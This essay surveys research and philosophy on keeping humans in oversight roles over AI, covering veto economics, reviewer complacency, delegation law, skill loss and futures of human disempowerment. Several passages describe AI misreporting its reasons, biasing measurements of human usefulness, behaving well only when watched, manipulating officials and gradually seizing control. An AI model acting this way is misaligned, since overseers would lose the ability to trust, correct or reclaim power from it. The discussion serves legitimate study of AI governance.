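Suppose the doctor has ten clues, ten clues have a precision of 1, and the background knowledge also has a precision of 1. If the doctor already has 40 per cent of the AI's clues, the expected errors are:

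| | Doctor alone | AI alone | Doctor who double-counts | Doctor who combines correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI has 10 clues | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.422 | 0.412 |
| AI has 20 clues | 0.500 | 0.333 | 0.350 | 0.327 |

The doctor should stay involved with the weaker AI even if she double-counts the clues they share, but once the AI has more than about 17 clues, she makes the result worse unless she combines the advice correctly. If she does combine it correctly, she improves the result whenever she has a clue the AI lacks. When the AI has 20 clues, it already has eight of her ten, so the improvement is small. At 25 clues, it has all ten and she adds nothing.

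When the doctor already has most of the AI's clues, a weak AI can make her decisions worse. If the overlap is 60 per cent, she does better without the AI unless it has more than four clues. If the overlap is above 75 per cent, a doctor who double-counts the shared clues never does better with the AI than the better of the two would do alone.

Amin and colleagues suggest training AI to predict what people are likely to miss, and teaching people to recognise when its advice repeats what they already know. Both would keep people useful for longer, but neither gives them a permanent role. Hospitals might eventually record every observation that doctors now make, and the AI would then have all the information those observations provide.

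Needing someone's information is also different from needing that person to decide. If the AI is better at combining clues, the doctor can tell it what she noticed at the bedside and let it make the diagnosis. Her independent information makes her worth consulting, but nothing in the model implies that she should have the final word.

### What happens to people who review AI's work

A reviewer also has to stay attentive, and *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that reviewing AI gradually weakens this ability. The paper surveys studies of AI agents, systems that carry out many steps of a task without detailed instructions. An agent may choose tools, change files and revise its plan faster than anyone can read what it is doing. It then asks the user for permission repeatedly, and users stop paying attention to what they approve.

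Even experienced people take shortcuts. In one study that Mitchell and colleagues cite, software developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable description of what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Other research has found that people are more likely to agree with an AI's answer if they see it before forming their own. An organisation may therefore think it has two independent opinions when the reviewer has just adopted the AI's.

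The problem can get worse with time. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in 1983 that the better a machine works, the less practice its operators get, so they are less prepared when it fails. Mitchell and colleagues find early signs of the same loss of skill among people who use AI. New workers may never acquire the skill. If developers use people's approvals to train later agents, careless approval would also teach those agents to repeat earlier mistakes.

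Mitchell and colleagues selected these studies to support a position, and much of the evidence on lost skills is preliminary. They still think human review can work, and recommend making reviewers pause to think, rotating them before they tire, and giving them regular practice without AI. Organisations could also ask reviewers for their own judgement before showing them the AI's. These measures take time, so a company that bought AI to work faster may not want to use them.

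### Checks on an AI with mistaken goals

These findings suggest that human review often works less well in practice than in theory. But most of the experiments assume that the AI is trying to do the right thing and sometimes gets it wrong. An AI might instead be pursuing the wrong goal. Greater intelligence wouldn't correct this, since it would only help the AI pursue that goal more effectively. The same fault could affect every copy of the AI and every decision it made.

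People are useful as a check on an AI when its goals may be wrong and their errors are independent of its errors. Suppose an AI makes 1,000 decisions, and ten are seriously harmful because its goals are slightly wrong. A human reviewer blocks five of the harmful decisions, but she also mistakenly blocks 2 per cent of the good ones, or about 20. Her veto is worthwhile if a harmful decision does more than four times as much harm as a good one does good, even though the AI is right in about 20 of the 25 cases where they disagree.

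If she instead relied on the AI's own account of its actions, she might stop only one harmful decision in 20. She would then stop half a harmful decision on average and still block about 20 good ones, so her veto would be justified only if stopping a harmful decision mattered about 40 times as much as losing a good one. Independence from the AI is not enough either, since someone who blocked decisions by tossing a coin would stop five harmful decisions and 495 good ones.

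The case for a veto also weakens as people gain evidence that the AI's goals are right. If only one decision in 10,000 were harmful, the first reviewer would lose about 400 good decisions for each harmful one she stopped. That tradeoff could be worthwhile for launching a missile, but not for ordering office supplies.

Another AI could also act as a check, and would not get tired. But AIs trained on similar data or by similar methods might share the same mistaken goals. People's goals have a different origin, so people are less likely to have the same fault. This is a good reason to keep some people outside the AI's influence, with their own skills and sources of information. The argument still depends on people being useful, so it would fail if they could build a better check than themselves.

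### Being right and being in charge

Some philosophers think people have a claim to decide even if they add nothing to the quality of the decisions. Your neighbour may know more about gardening than you do, but she has no right to replant your garden. The philosopher David Estlund uses the term "expert/boss fallacy" for the inference that someone should have authority over others just because she knows better.

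Estlund thinks the quality of decisions matters, and part of his case for democracy is that it tends to decide better than chance. But he also argues that a government must be able to justify its power to everyone with a reasonable point of view, and reasonable people will disagree about who the experts are. His argument is a strong objection to rule by human experts. It would be weaker against an AI whose superiority nobody could reasonably doubt, although people might agree that an AI was the best economist without agreeing that it was the best judge of how to live.

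Niko Kolodny gives a different explanation of why people object to being ruled. In *The Pecking Order* (2023), he argues that people have a complaint when they stand beneath someone else in a hierarchy. An equal vote helps to answer this complaint because no voter has more say than any other. A wise king's subjects would still have the complaint, even if his laws were good, because he would be above them.

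It is unclear whether an AI could be a superior in this sense. People don't feel ranked below the weather, however much it controls their lives. If an AI were only a machine, people might have no more complaint about its decisions than about a traffic light's, unless its owners were really giving the orders. If it were a person, it could certainly rank above humans, but under the blogger's proposal every digital mind might have one vote, as every human would. Humans would then be a permanent minority, outvoted by equals rather than ruled by a superior.

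Philip Pettit argues that a person isn't free if someone else has uncontrolled power to interfere with them, even if that power is never used. On his view, a slave whose kind master lets him do as he likes all day still isn't free, because he depends on the master's permission. People living under a benevolent AI would be in the same position if they had no way to stop it from changing its policy. The AI's benevolence would remove most of the danger of being in its power, but on this view it wouldn't make them free.

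### How governments already delegate to experts

Democracies give experts a great deal of power without letting them rule. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (Caputo, 2025) looks for lessons in American administrative law, which governs public agencies. Congress creates agencies because it lacks the expertise to regulate every medicine or power station itself. It then faces two problems that people would also have with a superhuman AI. The agency knows more than its overseers, and it may come to pursue different goals from the ones they had when they created it.

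When Congress delegates power to an agency, the law requires it to give the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, and to speak clearly if it wants the agency to decide a question of major importance. Caputo suggests that people could similarly give AIs defined tasks while keeping some decisions for themselves, such as how much risk to accept from dangerous systems and when armed forces may use autonomous AI.

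Courts supervise experts whose work they can't fully judge. A court may not know how much of a chemical is safe, but it can ask whether the agency that set the limit considered all the evidence and gave its real reasons. Lawyers call this hard look review. Agencies must also usually publish proposed rules and respond to public comments. People who live near a factory may know something the agency missed, and a chance to object makes the rule more legitimate.

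People still disagree about how much to trust experts, even with these safeguards. From 1984, under the *Chevron* decision, US courts deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. The Supreme Court ended that practice in 2024, reasoning that judges should interpret the law for themselves.

Caputo applies these ideas to deciding when a developer must run a full safety evaluation. People would set the AI's purpose, and the AI could do nearly all the work by researching the question and proposing a threshold. An accountable person could then accept or reject the threshold.

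But hard look review works only if the reasons given are the real ones. Mitchell and colleagues report that AI agents sometimes give explanations that don't reflect what drove their actions. Caputo hopes researchers will learn to examine an AI's internal workings well enough to tell whether its explanations are accurate. If they do, people might know more about an AI's reasons than a court can ever know about an official's, and the AI would be easier to supervise in that respect.

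### Governing without comparable minds

Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, is more pessimistic about extending such arrangements to superintelligence. Rost argues that theories of government have always rested on the unstated assumption that rulers and ruled have roughly comparable minds. To test what happens without this assumption, Rost imagines an AI with authority over one defined area, such as checking whether countries keep a treaty. Human institutions can overrule the AI and must renew its mandate regularly, and the AI at least tries to do its job.

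Rost applies six tests to this arrangement: whether the AI's authority is legitimate, whether anyone can hold it to account, whether people can correct it, whether they are free from domination, whether its power stays within limits, and whether society could cope if it failed. The arrangement has structural failures on four: legitimacy, domination, limits and coping with failure. Better design might fix the last two. Several AIs could check one another, and an independent body could enforce the limits. Rost thinks fixing the first two requires new political theory.

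An AI's decisions would lack legitimacy because citizens couldn't assess the reasons for them. A 200-page court judgment is hard to read, but a determined citizen could follow it. An AI's reasoning might be beyond any human's understanding even if engineers made every step visible. People would also still be dominated by the AI, because they might have a formal right to overrule it without being able to tell when to use that right.

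Even if a central bank is secretive, legislators can question its officials, see whether prices are rising and appoint someone else. If one of these safeguards is weak, the others still work. Rost argues that with a superintelligence they would all weaken together, because each depends on people's ability to judge the AI's performance.

The limits on an AI's power could also disappear without any breach of the law. Legislators who saw it do well in one area would have good reason to give it another. During a crisis it might act beyond its mandate, and people grateful for the result would approve afterwards. Problems also overlap, so an AI managing pandemics could reasonably ask for a say in travel and farming. Each step might be sensible, but after enough of them little would remain for anyone else to decide.

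Rost calls an imbalance of ability "radical" when overseers can no longer judge the AI well enough for the usual safeguards to work, so by definition the safeguards fail in that case. It is harder to say how often people would face such an imbalance. Checking an answer is often easier than finding one. A patient can tell that he has recovered without understanding the drug, and a country can see that it is at peace. People could probably supervise an AI quite well where results are quick and obvious, and much less well where it promised benefits in 200 years.

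### Whether good outcomes matter more than self-rule

The main reply to all these claims is that government exists for the good of those it affects. Bentham's Bulldog observes that nobody would ask people who know nothing about cancer to vote on which treatments to develop. Children can't vote, and few people think this wrongs them. If AIs governed much better than humans, they might prevent wars and famines that would otherwise kill millions of people. The right to vote would do little to protect those people. The blogger adds that most future minds may be digital, so human rule could exclude far more beings from government than AI rule would. By the blogger's figures, a handover might benefit billions of beings for each human who lost a say.

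Rost thinks the strongest case for rule by AI is that it would produce good outcomes, but points out that people need some way to tell whether the outcomes are good. An AI might report that health, wealth and satisfaction were all rising. People would then have to ask whether those were the right things to measure, and the AI might be the only one able to answer. People who accepted AI rule for its results might therefore be unable to notice if the results stopped justifying it, though this doesn't show that the outcomes would be bad.

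The comparison with children is also incomplete. Parents overrule a child partly so that she can grow into an adult who makes her own decisions, and their authority then ends. People under a superintelligence would never reach that point. The comparison with elected representatives is incomplete for a similar reason, since voters can dismiss their representatives.

Some of the disagreement disappears if we ask whose affairs an AI would be deciding. People have the strongest claim to decide about their own lives. Most of us would welcome advice from a matchmaker who had never arranged an unhappy marriage, but would refuse to let her choose for us, because we value choosing as well as being happy. People have a much weaker claim to decide what happens to others, such as billions of digital minds in distant solar systems. The blogger's compromise fits this distinction, since people would keep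 control of our solar system while AIs decided how to use nearly everything else.

That compromise would still leave hard cases on Earth, where one person's choices affect other people. A city that insisted on running its own hospitals might lose patients whom an AI could have saved. Those patients have a strong claim to competent care, and a majority's wish to govern itself doesn't obviously outweigh it. The city could let AI run the hospitals under rules that its citizens chose and could change, much as federal agencies operate under laws that Congress passes and can amend.

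People can also exercise self-rule by deciding to hand over power. If a large majority freely voted to let an AI govern, it would be odd to say the AI had simply imposed itself on them. But their grandchildren, who would not have voted, would be ruling themselves only if they could take the power back, which would require enough knowledge to judge the AI and enough control to replace it.

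## Roles held on condition, and the long-run future they imply

If citizens let AI run their hospitals but can take the hospitals back, the AI holds its role on condition. The conditional account treats human roles the same way. People keep a role as long as the best available arrangement that includes them does better than the best one without them, and they give up the role when that arrangement does worse.

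The comparison has to count every drawback on both sides. A person who approves an AI's decisions takes time, draws a salary and sometimes blocks a decision that was right. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), which grew out of a seminar of computer scientists, lawyers, psychologists and philosophers, points out that human intervention brings its own risks, which good oversight also has to reduce.

### When a veto is worth keeping

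Here is an invented example. An AI gets 2 per cent of its decisions wrong, and each error costs 100. Without human review, the expected loss is 0.02 × 100, or 2.00 per decision. Now suppose a person can veto the decisions. She catches half the errors, but she also wrongly blocks 1 per cent of the sound decisions, at a cost of 1 each. The expected loss is then

0.01 × 100 + 0.98 × 0.01 × 1 = 1.0098, or about 1.01.

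The veto roughly halves the loss, so she keeps it. As the AI improves, she has fewer errors to catch but still blocks almost as many sound decisions. If *e* is the AI's error rate, her veto prevents an average loss of 50*e* per decision and adds one of 0.01 × (1 − *e*). These are equal when *e* is about 0.02 per cent, and below that she loses the veto under the rule.

The threshold depends heavily on the stakes. If an error causes a loss of one million instead of 100, the veto is worth keeping until the AI makes only about 2 errors in 100 million decisions. A council could therefore let an AI issue parking permits by itself long before letting it control a dam.

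The calculation so far assumes that reviews cost nothing. If each review costs 0.20 in wages and delay, the first threshold rises from 0.02 to 0.42 per cent, so the reviewer loses her veto much sooner. She may also catch fewer errors than her employer assumes. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which people anchored on a model's score. The score didn't make their decisions more accurate, and in some conditions it increased racial disparity. Another study found that dermatologists became less accurate when they saw an AI's wrong answer. At an error rate of 2 per cent and a cost of 0.20 per review, a reviewer who catches fewer than about one error in ten isn't worth employing.

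Something close to this rule already appears in guidance for AI developers. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends relaxing the requirement for human approval as AI agents prove reliable, so that their autonomy is "earned rather than granted by default". How much approval an action needs depends on its risk and whether it can be reversed. The guidance also covers cases where nobody knows the error rate, which the rule alone does not. In those cases, people keep the veto until the AI has proved reliable, without first having to prove that their involvement helps.

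Proving that an AI's error rate is low enough may be hard. As a rule of thumb, an AI has to make about 3 ÷ *e* decisions without error before we can be 95 per cent confident that its error rate is below *e*. For a threshold of 0.02 per cent, that is 15,000 decisions, which a busy permit office might handle in a year. For a threshold of 2 in 100 million, it is 150 million, far more decisions than anyone makes about dams. Where the stakes are highest, people would need other evidence, such as an understanding of how the AI works inside.

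### Who does the measuring

A long record without errors would also mean little if the AI behaved well only because it knew that people were counting its errors. And an AI that reports on people's usefulness has a conflict of interest if it gains authority whenever they lose it. Even without lying, it could bias the report by measuring the things it does best. But human officials have a conflict of interest too, because their jobs depend on being found useful. A reviewer can claim that every decision she blocks would have caused a disaster, and this is hard to disprove because a blocked decision never takes effect.

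Airports partly solve this problem by inserting fake images of weapons into the X-ray scans of luggage and counting how many the screeners find. Hospitals and ministries could likewise plant errors in an AI's decisions and see how many the reviewers catch. They could also let a random sample of blocked decisions go ahead where little is at stake, to find out how often reviewers are wrong to block them. Neither test requires taking the AI's or the reviewers' word. But people can only plant errors they understand, and if an AI is far cleverer than people, its worst errors may be ones that nobody would think of planting.

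People must also agree on what to count. Someone who values self-rule can count it as a benefit of keeping the human role. If the AI never makes an error and the reviewer works for free, her veto lowers the total value by 0.01 per decision. If citizens think having the final say is worth more than that, they should keep the veto. The conditional account can therefore include self-rule, while making clear how much people give up for it.

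The weakness of this move is that anyone can justify keeping any role by putting a high enough value on it. It would help if the people who bear the risk of keeping the role set its value before seeing the results. Patients, for example, are better placed than doctors to say how much extra risk they would accept to have a human doctor decide.

### Whether people can take a role back

Applying the rule can change the result of the next comparison. Suppose a hospital scores 84 with doctors and 85 without them, so it stops using doctors for diagnosis. When it repeats the comparison five years later, the doctors are out of practice, and the hospital would score only 75 with them. The decision to drop the doctors caused most of this gap, but the administrators take the gap as evidence that they were right. If the doctors had kept practising alongside the AI, they might have learned enough from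 it to raise the score to 88.

*Adaptive Complementarity in Human-AI Systems* (2026) describes this feedback between delegation and lost skill. It adds that skills needn't fade together, and that a person who stops doing a task may get better at supervising it. The hospital should therefore compare its options over many years rather than in single years, and look at the particular skill that a role requires.

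Several recent papers model whether lost skill comes back. In *The enrichment paradox* (2026), people learn at a rate proportional to their existing skill multiplied by the share of tasks they still do themselves. Other things being equal, someone with 80 per cent of full skill who does half the work (a product of 0.4) learns forty times faster than someone with 1 per cent who does all of it (0.01). If a person's skill reaches zero, taking the AI away doesn't bring it back, because their learning rate is also zero.

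*Predictive Assistance and the Temporal Dynamics of Exploratory Compression* (2026) presents a more pessimistic model, in which a long period of heavy AI use can push people's abilities below a threshold. Their abilities then keep declining even if AI use returns to its old level. People can get back above the threshold through retraining, apprenticeships, or a rule that doctors make their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's. *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (2026) finds that a more capable AI makes lasting dependence more likely, because even people who start with more skill can end up losing it.

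None of these papers measures how quickly real professions lose their skills. *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* describes its model as stylised. The claim that lost skill never returns assumes that people learn only from the skill they still have, but they could also learn from books, recordings or the AI itself. The US Naval Academy stopped teaching officers to navigate by the stars in the late 1990s, when satellite navigation seemed to make it unnecessary. It brought the lessons back in 2015, partly because of worries about cyberattacks.

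The academy could do this because the navy still owned its ships and could order officers to attend the lessons. A parliament that had given AI control of the army, the courts and the power grid could train thousands of excellent administrators but be unable to put them in charge of any of these. People can relearn a skill with a teacher and some time, but they can take back power only if the AI hands it over or they have kept some means of making it do so.

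In *On visions of a good future for humanity*, the economist Jakub Growiec describes how people might lose those means. He imagines an AI that at first lets people decide matters less important to it, and later narrows that freedom. The loss might begin as partial and voluntary, then suddenly become permanent and coercive. Each early step could pass the conditional account's test. A city might replace its tax inspectors because AI makes fewer mistakes, then its auditors, then its police, and find that nobody is left who could reverse any of these decisions. Part of a human auditor's value is therefore that she helps the city take back the other roles if it needs to, and a test of her auditing alone would miss this.

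Measurement errors make this worse. Suppose human reviewers add 2 points to a hospital's score, but each year's test is typically off by 2 points in either direction. The test has about a 16 per cent chance of wrongly showing that they lower the score. If one bad result ends their role for good, they have about an 82 per cent chance of losing it within ten years, although they were worth keeping throughout. If they lose it only after three bad results in a row, the chance falls to about 3 per cent, provided each year's error is independent of the others.

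People should therefore not lose a role easily if it would be hard to restore. A hospital could also preserve the option of returning decisions to doctors by having them review one decision in twenty, chosen at random. That would take a twentieth of the work of reviewing everything and would keep some doctors in practice.

### Whether human worth would depend on output

The pure version of the conditional account applies the same with-and-without comparison to humanity as a whole. It holds that humanity should cease to exist if the world would go better without it. This makes even humanity's survival conditional, which contradicts the common belief that a person's basic claims don't depend on what she contributes.

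The pure version can be more or less harsh, depending on what it counts. If it counts only output, a person is worth what she produces. If it also counts welfare, her happiness counts in her favour even if she never works, but she would still lose her place if digital minds could get more happiness out of the same resources.

Van Belle (2026), in *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development*, imagines a superintelligence evaluating humanity. His sample scorecard rates how well people helped create AI. They get their best mark for the money they invested and lose marks for the quality of the data they supplied and the purposes they gave AI. Van Belle intends the scorecard as a reason to behave better, and says he has no empirical evidence for the moral principles he suggests an AI might hold.

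He also suggests that an AI might value people for experiences it can't have, such as falling in love or enjoying a meal. If the AI keeps people because their experiences interest it, their role is still conditional, and the AI might one day learn to have such experiences itself. But if the experiences matter because they are good for the people who have them, they matter whether or not the AI is interested.

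A two-level version avoids making human worth depend on output. It gives everyone an unconditional right to life and to enough to live on, and applies the conditional rule only to jobs and offices. People already live with this arrangement. For example, a pilot whose eyesight fails loses her licence, but a hospital must still treat her.

The law makes a similar distinction. Chesterman's *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) separates two reasons for treating something as a legal person. Legislatures give companies that status for convenience, for example so that a business can own property and sign contracts in its own name. They could abolish a type of company that had stopped being useful. Human beings are legal persons simply because they are human. Under the two-level version, people keep this second kind of standing even if they become useless in every office they hold.

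Courts could still undermine it by making personhood depend on ability. In a New York case that Chesterman discusses, the court refused to treat a chimpanzee called Tommy as a legal person, reasoning that rights presuppose duties, which he couldn't carry out. Critics replied that infants and people in comas have no such duties either. If AIs ran the courts and expected every person to carry out duties too complicated for humans, the same reasoning could exclude all of us. Chesterman therefore thinks the question may one day be whether AI will recognise people, rather than whether people should recognise AI.

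The two levels are also harder to separate than the pilot's case suggests. She can rely on the hospital partly because she and other patients can vote, sue and complain to newspapers. If people lost every office that AI could fill better, they would have a guarantee but no way to enforce it. A defender of the two-level version should therefore put a few powers on the protected level, including the power to check that the guarantee still holds and restore it if it doesn't. People would keep these powers even if they used them clumsily.

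### Five long-run futures

The two versions permit different futures:

| Future | Everything is conditional | Protection is unconditional |
|---|---|---|
| Partners | Lasts while people add value | Lasts while people add value, and they have support afterwards |
| Property-owning retirees | Lasts while their ownership is useful | They keep enough to live on, but perhaps not everything they own |
| Wards | Lasts while keeping them is worth the cost | They stay, whatever they contribute |
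| Enhanced people | They must keep up or go | They may refuse, and lose only their roles |
| Gradual disappearance | Permitted, and perhaps required | Permitted only if people freely choose it |

People could remain partners indefinitely if AI never got far beyond them. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer considers the possibility that AI will understand every subject about as well as a talented person could understand one after a lifetime of study. People could then still contribute usefully to its decisions, with a lot of effort and help. Conitzer doubts this will happen, because humans appeared only recently and it would be surprising if they were already close to the limit of intelligence.

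If the partnership ended, people who owned enough could become retirees of the kind Hanson describes. But being an owner is also a role, and under the pure version people would lose it too if companies ran better without idle shareholders. The two-level version guarantees them only enough to live on. Hanson's retirees therefore need property law that protects owners whether or not they are useful, which neither version promises.

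### What life as a ward might be like

People with neither work nor property could still live as wards of AI, which would look after them as a guardian looks after a child. Conitzer explores this in a series of imagined memoirs by humans who serve ants. The humans stand for superintelligent AI and the ants for us. He assumes that the humans do what the ants want, as far as the ants' own concepts allow, and asks whether the result would be good.

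In one memoir, the humans may take only actions that ants could recognise, such as steering an infected ant away from the colony. They know that a fungus is killing the ants, but may not use an antifungal because it is too far beyond an ant's understanding. Many colonies collapse. For people, the equivalent would be a veto over everything they couldn't understand, which might deprive them of cures they couldn't have imagined.

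In another memoir, the humans have more freedom, but the Ant Hill is a sacred concept that nobody may alter. Human scientists fill laboratories on Mars, work to prevent new diseases and plan to steer the Earth to safety as the sun changes. The ants live as they always have, without knowing what a planet is. They are very safe, but they will never get the chance to spread to other planets in slightly different ant hills, even if they would have liked to.

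The humans in the last memoir try to work out what the ants would want if they understood what humans understand. A council studies the ants and concludes, after some controversy, that they would probably like a few ants to travel close to the speed of light so that they could watch other colonies develop quickly. Conitzer doubts that there is a fact about what ants would want, since ants that could understand the question would no longer be like ants. If the council maximised the ants' pleasure instead, it would be acting on its own idea of what is good for them.

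People would be easier to look after than ants in that they can say what they want. A ward who disliked her house, her food or her doctor could complain, and a well-meaning AI would know what to change. But she could not complain in the same way about choices she was unable to understand. The closest legal model may be New Zealand's Whanganui River, Chesterman's example of personhood that protects something without giving it power. Human guardians speak for the river and have to decide what is good for it, just as the council decides for the ants.

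Some writers on AI risk expect this kind of future and call it permanent disempowerment. They argue that supporting humanity would take so little of a superintelligence's resources that even one that cared only slightly about people would keep them, and would probably look after them well. They compare this to how we would treat a civilisation of intelligent octopuses if we could save it easily and safely. They also argue that being useless might protect people from mistreatment. Factory-farmed animals suffer because farmers have a use for them, and an AI that had no use for people would lack that reason to make their lives worse.

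Critics doubt that a superintelligence would spare humans just because doing so would take few resources. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky compares hoping that a superintelligence will leave humans some sunlight to asking a billionaire for a little money. Earth receives about one two-billionth of the sun's light. The same fraction of a $10 billion fortune is $5, which any billionaire could spare, but strangers can't count on getting it. One reply is that humanity as a whole is harder to overlook than one stranger, and that people do spend money on saving endangered species, though many species have died out anyway.

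Even the optimists accept that people would keep little beyond a small share of the universe. To use the Earth's materials sooner, an AI might also scan everyone and rebuild them later, which would preserve humanity only if the copies were the same people. An AI that looks after people may also come to manage how many of them there are, as well as their comfort.

### Enhancement and disappearance

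Conitzer sets aside the possibility of people merging with machines, so his stories don't apply to humans who change enough to understand what AI is doing. Such people might remain partners for a while longer. Under the pure version, merging would hardly be a free choice, since anyone who refused would lose her claim to a place along with her job. Under the two-level version, a surgeon could turn down a brain implant and live on her guaranteed income, though she might still feel pressed to accept it if she lived for surgery.

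Humanity could also dwindle without anyone deciding that it should. Under the pure version, this is acceptable if the world goes better as a result. The two-level version forbids pushing people into childlessness, but that doesn't guarantee that humanity continues. Anyone who wants that guarantee would have to add humanity's continuation as a further unconditional aim.

Conitzer raises a case that tests whether someone accepts the pure version. Suppose there are facts about right and wrong, and a superintelligence discovers that the right thing to do is to let humanity gradually go extinct and fill the universe with a society of a particular kind of lizard. Someone who accepts the pure version would agree to this if the evidence were good enough, because that version makes even humanity's survival conditional. Anyone who would refuse whatever the evidence has at least one commitment that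 the conditional account can't supply.

### Why guarantees may have to come early

If people want some protections to be unconditional, they may have to secure those protections while AI still needs something from them. Mohseni draws on a result from the theory of conflict, which is that a side growing stronger can't credibly promise to keep today's terms because it will be able to break them later. The weakening side may therefore prefer to act while it still can.

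Suppose the world produces 100 units in each of the next two decades. Humans could certainly stop AI now, but the fight would destroy 30 units in each decade, leaving them 140 in total. If they don't fight, AI will be strong enough by the second decade to give them only 10. Even if it gave them everything in the first decade, they would end up with 110, so they do better by fighting. A deal that gave humans 75 units in each decade would be better for both sides, since humans would get 150 instead of 140 and AI would get 50 instead of nothing. The deal fails only because nothing would make AI keep it in the second decade.

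An AI with goals of its own has a reason to want a guarantee that will bind it later, but only while humans can still stop it. People would be much worse placed to ask for the same guarantee in the second decade, when they could offer only gratitude in return.

Chesterman's main concern is that human law should keep its authority over whatever people create, and he sets out several legal options. States could declare that only human beings and their collective institutions may be legal persons. They could make it a crime to build self-aware or self-replicating machines. They could let AIs act on behalf of humans but never in their own name, or agree on an international charter so that no country changes the rules alone. He recommends "guardianship today, openness tomorrow", meaning that AI should remain property for now, but lawmakers should reconsider if a system ever shows lasting consciousness,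 empathy and accountability.

On this approach, it is AI that holds its status on condition, and people decide whether it has met the condition. Chesterman recognises that licences and penalties work only if the state can compel obedience, and that a superintelligence might evade them or manipulate the officials in charge. Passing a statute is therefore not enough. People could also use their present leverage to get AIs that will uphold the statute, for example by refusing to let AI run chip factories until its developers had shown that it would keep the guarantee.

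Chesterman also takes some comfort from history, because the range of legal persons has widened slowly and rarely shrunk. But it has sometimes shrunk quickly. In 1935 Germany stripped its Jewish citizens of their citizenship, and worse persecution followed. They had held their rights under a constitution that was only sixteen years old.

### The danger of fixing too much

Guarantees that bind a future AI also bind future people, who may know better than we do. The framers of the US Constitution forbade any amendment before 1808 that would have let Congress ban the import of slaves. They did so to protect a bargain that some states had insisted on, and for twenty years Congress could not end one of the worst practices of the time. A permanent clause would have done far more harm.

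Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, therefore recommends keeping options open. Its paper *How to Make the Future Better* proposes that governments delay decisions about who controls space and make any new institutions of global government explicitly temporary. It also proposes slowing the growth of AI's abilities and trying to prevent anyone from using AI to become a dictator.

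The reasoning depends partly on how good the future is likely to be. Forethought's *Better Futures* suggests that humanity has a better than 80 per cent chance of surviving this century, but that if it survives, the future will probably be less than 10 per cent as good as it could be. If these figures are exactly 80 and 10, the expected value is 8 per cent of the best future. A guarantee that made survival certain and changed nothing else would raise this to 10 per cent. But if the guarantee also froze today's values, and this halved the expected quality of the future, the expected value would be 5 per cent, which is worse than with no guarantee. The figures are guesses, but they show how guaranteeing survival could make the expected future worse.

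A temporary guarantee has the opposite problem. If it expires in 2060, people will have to renegotiate it with whatever leverage they have then, which may be none, so they could lose the protection when they most need it.

Under the two-level version, decisions about who holds which office, how many votes digital minds have or who owns other solar systems could be temporary, since people might well get them wrong. Protection against killing and starvation could be permanent, because those harms can't be undone and it is hard to imagine a moral discovery that would make people regret ruling them out. Germany's constitution works in roughly this way, since parliament can amend most of it but no majority can amend the principle that human dignity is inviolable.

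Even a guarantee this narrow needs a definition of whom it protects. If it covers only unmodified members of our species, it could leave out a great-grandchild with an artificial memory. Under Greaves and MacAskill's broader definition of "human", an AI that counted as our descendant could let the rest of us die and still claim to have kept the guarantee.
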